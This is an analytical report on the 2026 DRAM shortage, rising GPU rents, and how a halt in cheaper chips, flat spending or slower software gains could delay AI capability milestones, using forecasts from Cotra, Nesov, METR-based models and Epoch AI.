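In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier, and prices for the low-power version about four times, according to SemiAnalysis. Figures for later in the year disagree, though they all come from the research firm TrendForce or from press reports it cites.

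| Quarter of 2026 | Increase in contract prices, TrendForce's forecasts | Increase in contract prices, press reports cited by TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Second | – | about 80% |
| Third | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | about 20% |

The forecasts come from TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The higher figures come from Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Revenue provides a partial check. DRAM makers' revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter to $192.6 billion, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If all DRAM prices had risen 40%, manufacturers would have shipped 11% less, but TrendForce describes shipments as growing. The 40% figure probably applies only to some types of memory or some buyers, so the lower series is a better guide to the whole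 market.

Memory prices were rising more slowly by the end of 2026, but memory was not getting easier to buy. In November the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said that customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they asked for (EconoTimes, *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*, 2026). Industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). Such a drop is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's account of growing shipments unless the cuts mostly affect buyers without long-term contracts.

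Samsung is committing 60–70% of its capacity to binding multi-year contracts, according to *Samsung* (Chen, 2026). By August 2026, manufacturers had allocated much of their capacity for the next year, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Contracts with price caps cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, so reported average contract prices rise less than they would in an open market. As in 1993, small buyers are the most exposed because they have to compete for the remaining supply. The contracts also make it less risky for manufacturers to build new factories, since part of the output already has a buyer.

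### Why more memory takes years

A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to build. New fabs from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and the Japanese flash-memory maker Kioxia will not reach volume production until late 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Micron will not start installing equipment at its new factory in Hiroshima until the second half of 2028.

Memory makers could once increase output faster by shrinking memory cells so that each wafer held more bits. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. To fit more cells on a wafer, engineers made the capacitors taller and narrower, until they reached the shape that SemiAnalysis compares to upright drinking straws. Each capacitor now holds so few electrons that its signal is hard to distinguish from noise. DRAM density has stagnated as a result, so manufacturers depend more on new buildings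 and equipment to increase output.

Manufacturers have also chosen to expand cautiously. The research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to deliberate "supply discipline", in which producers put profit ahead of volume. The 2023 glut gave them reason to be cautious, and with only three large producers, this restraint is easier to maintain than it was in the 1990s.

Expensive memory also raises the price of AI computing. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that an Nvidia processor expected by 2027 could carry 384 gigabytes. At those prices, its memory alone would cost about $9,000 to $17,000, compared with $26,000 for a complete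 Nvidia H100 in 2025.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 50% in 2027. If both figures are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%. That drop looks too large given how fast these companies are ordering accelerators, but even a much smaller shift toward memory would leave less money for processors.

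### Why old GPUs became more valuable

H100 rents rose, although in 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its Blackwell chips, because an accelerator normally loses value when a better one appears. Before the rise, the investor Michael Burry had argued that technology companies were exaggerating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips stay useful.

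The best-documented series of rental prices is SemiAnalysis' monthly survey of one-year H100 contracts. The firm surveys more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers, and checks their answers against actual transactions. Most GPU rental takes place under contracts like these, but SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in this market because it sells the data and arranges some rentals. The table compares the survey with a broader index that combines survey answers with prices collected online, as described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

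| Period | H100 per hour, one-year contract | H100 per hour, composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The middle of the range of contract rents rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its level of two years earlier. The composite index barely moved over the same months. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand usually keep their prices fixed and let the number of idle chips vary. From February 2026 they had no idle H100s left, but their prices did not reflect the shortage.

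Rising memory prices helped push up GPU rents. From January 2026, AI server manufacturers raised their prices by far more than their costs had risen, to protect themselves against further cost increases. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new data centers, which left more customers competing for the GPUs already in use. AI developers also renewed their contracts on old chips instead of giving them up.

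An old chip is worth what it would cost to do the same work on a new one. In early September 2026 a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, according to 정. It does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so an hour on an H100 was worth about $2.97 to anyone who could use either. The actual rent was $3.28, perhaps because some customers could not get a B200. If the B200's rent fell to $4, an hour on an H100 would be worth $1.76 by the same calculation.

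Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, increased demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that the cheapest of these models completed a task for about a fifth of what a closed model of comparable quality cost, and that customers could lower the cost further by running them on rented GPUs. Ornn runs a market for computing power and benefits if GPUs hold their value, but SemiAnalysis also found strong demand for older chips from users of open-weight models.

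Rents rose for only some old GPUs. Sarı found that the median advertised rent for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

The rental figures after April 2026 are volatile and come from less thoroughly documented indexes. The H100's rent moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 in the month before its September peak. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put implied rents in late November at $9.52 for a B200, up that week, and $10.85 for the newer B300, down that week. The Information reported unsold servers at about the same time. These mixed signals could mark the start of a decline in rents, but a few weeks of data aren't enough to establish that.

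The supply of new computing power kept growing throughout. According to Epoch AI, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

### Demand shock or technological halt?

In a demand shock, buyers want more than factories can make, and prices rise above the cost of production. In a technological halt, the cost of production stops falling. Prices follow a similar path in both cases, but only a demand shock ends when new factories open.

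Profit margins help to distinguish a demand shock from a pure halt. If the memory makers' gross margin fell from its July 2026 level of 86% to 50%, the same memory would be 72% cheaper. Most of the recent price increase is therefore extra profit, which is expected in a demand shock. In a pure halt, margins would stay level or shrink.

Comparing a new product with the one it replaces can also show whether technical progress has slowed. It probably has if the new product still offers no more per dollar after a few years on the market, as happened with 6-terabyte drives. This comparison is less reliable during a shortage, because sellers can charge for the extra performance. At September 2026 rents, a B200 offered only about 10% more arithmetic per dollar than an H100, because its owners could charge more for it. Measured by purchase price, the first Blackwell chips had offered 76% more.

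The clearest evidence of whether a slowdown in falling prices will last comes only after supply recovers. Memory became much cheaper after new factories opened in the mid-1990s. Hard-drive shipments recovered in 2012, but by 2017 the price of storage still had not returned to its earlier trend.

By these standards, the current memory shortage is mainly a demand shock, but memory was already getting cheaper only slowly before it began. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that memory prices had returned to 2007 levels, according to TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026). If the shortage made memory five to ten times more expensive, the amount of memory a dollar bought had grown by only about 9–14% a year between 2007 and 2025. After the shortage, prices could therefore fall steeply at first, as profits return to normal, and then slow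 to roughly that rate. AI chips would get cheaper again too, but memory would make up a growing share of their cost.

### What forecasters expect for 2027 and 2028

Samsung expects the memory shortage to be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year ever and demand to exceed supply even beyond 2030. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) adds that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can start up. These companies know their own construction schedules better than anyone, but they have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since worried customers are more willing to sign long contracts.

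Outside forecasters are less pessimistic about prices. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Together, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year. The research firm Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell thinks the gap between supply and demand will narrow considerably in 2027, and that the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026).

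For 60 years, memory makers have rushed to build factories when prices were high, and prices have crashed when the factories all opened at about the same time. Some people expect this to happen again. An expert interviewed by Fortune expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that shares in memory makers stopped rising in July 2026 because investors feared that the companies were building too much.

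Prices will probably stay high for most of 2027, since few of the new fabs will be producing much before the end of that year. Prices in 2028 are much harder to predict. Fabs planned during the shortage will start adding supply that year, and prices could fall very quickly if AI companies have slowed their spending by then. Dataquest's March 1995 forecast was wrong within about a year, even though its analysts had counted the industry's capacity factory by factory.

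## How much later would advanced AI arrive if prices stopped falling?

If chips stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, AI progress would probably slow by about a fifth for as long as companies kept raising their spending at today's rate. The delay would be much longer once spending levelled off, because cheaper chips would then have been almost the only source of extra computation. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether AI reaches a given level before or after spending stops growing.

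### The argument from cheap hardware

The oldest forecasts did not account for spending. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing would match a human brain, extended the price trend, and concluded that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a higher estimate for the brain. He expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as a human brain by about 2020, and machines to match human intelligence by 2029. Both men thought the software would follow. Moravec argued that slow machines had held AI research back, and that programmers would find good methods once they could afford the computing to try them.

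The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gives his estimate for the brain as 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which costs about $800 at the H100's 2025 price. Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s still costs about $260,000. If computing per dollar grew 40% a year, that would fall to $1,000 in about 2042. If prices stopped falling, it never would. But AI companies built today's models without waiting for prices to fall that far, by spending billions of dollars on machines that no household could buy.

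Carey noted in 2018 that much of the growth in AI computation came from spending. Over six years the computation used in the largest AI experiments had risen 300,000-fold, or about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. At that pace, an experiment that cost $10 million in 2018 would cost $20 billion within about four years, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. Within six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. The trend could not continue. Training computation for the leading language models has grown more slowly since 2020, at fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so the same budgets have lasted longer.

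Carey also asked what milestones the trend would reach before the money ran out. One possible milestone was the computation needed to simulate a brain for the eighteen years of a childhood, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a middling estimate of the brain's computing speed. Carey expected the largest experiments to pass it by about 2022. By the estimates in Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), they passed it around 2025. The resulting models were very capable, but they did not reach human-level ability in everything at once.

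### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Hardware prices were one of several inputs. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on what one brain does while growing up, and the highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was based on all of evolution. In the forecast, the requirement falls over time, and transformative AI becomes possible in the first year that somebody can afford a training run large enough to meet it. The largest affordable run grows with both spending and price-performance.

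In her central case, she assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The middle of the resulting forecast was about 2050.

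With those numbers, each year from 2025 onwards adds 0.5 doublings from spending, 0.4 from hardware and about 0.4 from algorithms. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about 30% of the progress at first, and half of it once spending reaches its ceiling. A plateau in chip prices would have delayed Cotra's date by many years, because most of the progress was still to come in 2020.

Progress has been faster than Cotra expected. In 2022 she moved her middle estimate to about 2040, and lately she has been surprised over much shorter periods. In January 2026 she forecast that year's progress on the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR, where she now works. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The best model in January managed about five hours. Her middle forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with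 a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a model released ten weeks after that one had reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66. In November the best models were finishing tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That is about 40 hours, the level she had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year.

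### How much of the growth comes from cheaper chips?

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. Price-performance growth of 40% a year multiplies that by 1.4, which gives 4.9, close to the fivefold annual growth in training computation. Because the two factors multiply, it is fairest to compare them in doublings. Spending adds 1.8 doublings a year and price-performance adds 0.5, or about 21% of the growth. Using Epoch's figure of 49% for price-performance growth would raise that share to 24%.

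Nesov gets a similar split by comparing training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Computing speed rose about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. A training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, including the buildings and networks, so costs rose 2.35-fold a year. If that continued, the system of 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov thought barely plausible. The system of 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had transformed the economy by then.

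Once spending levels off, computation can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year on Nesov's figures. Training systems would become 2,000 times as powerful from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

It might also buy less than the first. Developers have trained models mostly on text written by people, and the largest disclosed collections hold about 40 trillion tokens. The most efficient designs use only a small part of the model for each token, and they need more data for the same amount of computation. Nesov calculates that a $140 billion system would ideally train such a model on 1,400 trillion tokens. Reaching that total would mean using the largest collections about 35 times over, which is past the point where repeating text helps.

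### Would chips keep improving if spending stopped growing?

Nesov may underestimate the slowdown, because the 40% annual growth in price-performance depends on research spending. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor counts made the next one about 17% harder, and growing research budgets compensated. If sales of AI chips stopped growing, those budgets would probably stop growing too. If price-performance follows the same pattern, its growth would fall from 40% a year to about 21% after ten years and 14% after twenty under a constant research effort. Computing would become about 60 times cheaper in those twenty years, compared with 840 times at a steady 40%.

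So flat spending would slow chip improvement considerably but not stop it. The slowdown could come late, because a new manufacturing process takes years to develop and research funded by the AI boom will still be reaching the market in the 2030s. Sales of phones and ordinary computers also fund some chip research. A decade of flat spending would be much more damaging than a pause of two or three years.

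A reader of Nesov's post made the opposite objection, that computing would keep getting cheaper because chip companies would have to give up their high profit margins once demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing all the avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. At an improvement of 1.4-fold a year, that equals less than three of the 22 years of progress. If the cut came early, it would only make the later slowdown look sharper.

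### Has spending begun to level off?

The world's stock of AI computing is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. It has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025 and that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of that year. The latest yearly figure, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold. New sales show signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that these are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

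Individual companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI computers at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's share was rising because its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, their combined share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that continuing fourfold growth from that point would require the world's investment in AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

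Money is not yet the main obstacle, at least for the leading AI companies. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded from a study of Anthropic that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop them. The cloud companies that own most of the data centers are closer to their limits. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep growing. Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites one very large data center that will take four to five years to build and another that will take two. It expects most to take closer to two years because companies build them in phases. It estimates that a major expansion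 of an existing fab also takes about two years.

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for global accelerator spending in 2030 to $923 billion, citing slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, tighter financing and delayed data centers (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026). Total AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. If chips make up half of that, as they did at New Carlisle, the forecast implies that spending on them will grow by only about 17% a year until 2030. The half share is a guess, but growth would be far below 3.5-fold even if it is well off. The spending boom would then end roughly when Nesov expected.

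The stock of computing power would keep growing for a while even if yearly purchases stopped rising. When the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, that year's purchases make up about 62% of it. If companies then bought the same number of equally good chips every year and each chip lasted five years, the stock would triple before levelling off.

### From computation to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI progress depends on computation. The model starts from two trends that were close to exponential from 2019 to 2025: the time horizon of the best models, which doubled every seven months, and the computation OpenAI used for research and training.

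The first equation makes capability depend on the product of algorithms and computation:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used to train the model, and A is the quality of the algorithms. An A of 2 means that a developer can do with one operation what once took two.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computation that researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. A grows at a steady rate only when the growth of E exactly offsets this difficulty, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Algorithms therefore improve steadily only because companies keep running more experiments.

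If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's computation, the equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

Growth here means doublings per year. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Both trends had been steady for years, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon.

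Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant. To vary computation but not algorithms, they used two families of open models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. Across 30 data points, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test (R² = 0.91). Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same text, so the larger ones had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

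The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training computation makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude but comes from only two model families, and the line bends down slightly at the top.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's plans for spending on computing up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, computation would keep growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay for such tasks would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

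These delays assume that price-performance goes on improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so a plateau would lengthen them.

The researchers also tried changing two of their assumptions. When the model includes the work of human researchers as well as experiments, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45%, nearly as much as before. The second change has a larger effect. If γ declines as models grow, as the bend in the line suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more computation.

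### Does the forecast hold up in late 2026?

The 2033 date already looks much too late. If a working month is 167 hours, the models of November 2026 are two doublings away from a one-month time horizon. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in about 14 months, and growth in OpenAI's computing is not due to slow before then. If the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they would reach it in about seven months.

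This acceleration is a problem for the model, which assumes a fixed ratio between this growth rate and that of computation. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold, but computation did not speed up to match. OpenAI's computation grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The company planned to triple its spending on computing to $50 billion in 2026, which Epoch AI expected to bring about another fourfold increase. The ratio between the two growth rates has therefore nearly doubled.

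A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Developers used little of it before 2024 and then moved a growing share of their computation to it, which can raise the time horizon faster than total computation grows. Because that share cannot rise forever, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early-2026 figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, though it had not slowed by November. If this explanation is right, progress over the next few years will still depend on computation about as much as it did before 2024.

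The measurements are getting less reliable. METR's January test included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

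A model can also have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still fall short of what most people mean by advanced AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the recent pace and three years at the old one. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the real lag may be longer. AI that does a researcher's whole job could therefore still arrive as late as the 2030s,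 and the slowdown in computation could matter a great deal.

### What a plateau in price would do

The proportional rule can be used to separate the effect of a price plateau from that of a halt in spending. The table starts from today's growth, with spending up 3.5-fold a year and price-performance up 40%, and shows how long the time horizon would take to double in other cases. One column assumes the old pace as the baseline and the other assumes the recent pace.

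| Growth in spending per year | Growth in price-performance per year | Growth in computation per year | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 40% | 4.9-fold | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 3.5-fold | 0% | 3.5-fold | 9 months | 4.6 months |
| 20% | 40% | 68% | 21 months | 11 months |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 61 months | 31 months |
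| 0% | 40% | 40% | 33 months | 17 months |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | about 10 years | 5 years |

If prices stop falling while spending is booming, each doubling takes only about a quarter longer. If they stop when spending is growing by 20% a year, each doubling takes nearly three times as long. The rule overstates the slowdown when neither spending nor price-performance grows. It predicts no progress at all, but in the underlying equations, researchers who run the same number of experiments every year still improve their algorithms, though more and more slowly.

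When the plateau begins therefore matters as much as whether it happens. Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person 40 hours at the end of 2026, and the milestone is a task that takes a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. Suppose also that spending grows 3.5-fold a year until the end of 2028 and 20% a year after that, while price-performance grows 40% a year until the plateau begins.

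| Start of the price plateau | Year-long tasks, starting from the 7-month pace | Year-long tasks, starting from the 3.6-month pace |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau | end of 2032 | autumn 2028 |
| 2027 | end of 2043 | start of 2030 |
| 2029 | early 2040 | autumn 2028 |
| 2031 | mid-2036 | autumn 2028 |
| 2033 | end of 2032 | autumn 2028 |

At the recent pace, models reach the milestone before the spending boom ends, so even an immediate plateau delays it by little more than a year, and a later one doesn't delay it at all. At the old pace, models are still short of the milestone when spending slows, and a plateau that begins in 2027 adds eleven years. Most of that delay comes after 2028, when added spending can no longer make up for chips that don't improve.

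The exact years are not very reliable because they depend on a ratio that has already changed once. The rule also assumes that AI progress responds immediately to changes in computation. In a comment on Nesov's post, one reader guessed that if the growth of computation slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the machines they already have. Such a lag would shorten all the longer delays in the table, since AI would have two or three more years to reach a milestone before a plateau slowed progress.

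## Can better software make up for hardware that stops improving?

Software has been improving faster than chips, so if chip prices stopped falling, that would remove the smaller of the two technical sources of cheaper AI. Better software would probably keep making existing abilities cheaper. It is far less certain to keep producing more capable models, because much of the measured progress may have come from running a few inventions at ever larger scale.

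### Measuring progress in software

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers can reach the same performance with less training computation:

gain = computation needed with the old method ÷ computation needed with the new method

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that METR (2026) uses to study AI research, programmers try to train a small language model to a set accuracy at predicting text as fast as possible on eight H100s. In March 2026 the record was about 86 seconds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. That implies the 2019 methods would take about 17 hours on the same eight H100s. At October 2026 rental prices, training on this hardware would cost about $365 with the 2019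 methods and about 50 cents with the record-setting ones.

Researchers estimate software progress by comparing how much computation it took to train models that perform equally well, since nobody retrains the largest models with old methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI applied a statistical version of this method to hundreds of language models and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho raised his best guess to a factor of ten a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

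Other estimates spread even further. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6-fold a year for algorithms alone, with the data and the size of the model held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers learn to match an ability that some model already has. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.)

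The table shows how long the cost of training a model of a given ability would take to fall by a factor of 1,000 at each of these rates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Price-performance grows 40% a year | Price plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.6 years | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

If software improves threefold a year, a hardware plateau adds a year and a half. But the table covers abilities that AI already has, and software helps most with those. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training computation. Distillation only works once someone has built the stronger model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model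 Development?* (2026) concludes that advances at the frontier came mainly from training computation, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, and that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

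Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for the ones they could not test brought the total to a factor of about 76, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho's 2024 trend implies for 2012 to 2023.

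Most of the gap closed when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer was about 6 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Extending both trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives:

total gain of about 3,360 = 352 (transformer) × 3.7 (balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else)

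The first two factors grow with scale and account for 88% of the gain, counted in doublings. The rest is a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

A measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from training larger models rather than from new inventions. Suppose a company adopts a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token, then trains larger models every year without inventing anything else. Its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The 63% growth would end if the company stopped increasing the size of its models.

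The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extended the trend by a factor of about 100,000 to get these results. They also ran no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, because models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation. Data could keep improving even if the stock of chips stayed fixed, although some of the best methods for producing it need a large model.

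A plateau in computing prices would not by itself stop the software gains that depend on scale, as long as spending on training kept rising. If spending levelled off too, much of software progress would slow along with hardware progress.

In the most pessimistic version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. But they suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Researchers who knew that their hardware would not grow would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. It is hard to judge from past progress how much they would find, because the best-funded laboratories were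 not looking for such methods.

### How much computation does a new idea need?

Researchers also use computation to find and test new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

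Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could show that the result was unchanged without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for short tests. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among processors, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

For the other innovations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Even with price-performance growing 40% a year, spending on each innovation has to rise about 1.8-fold a year to keep up, and it would have to rise 2.5-fold if price-performance stopped improving. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $760,000 at October 2026 rental prices with chips running at peak speed, a small expense for a large AI company but more than most university groups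 could afford.

Barnett also estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation that trained GPT-2, and that a cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. The true share might be higher, because researchers under a cap can run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early. It might also be lower, because the estimates omit failed experiments and most of the later work that checks whether an idea holds up in a large model.

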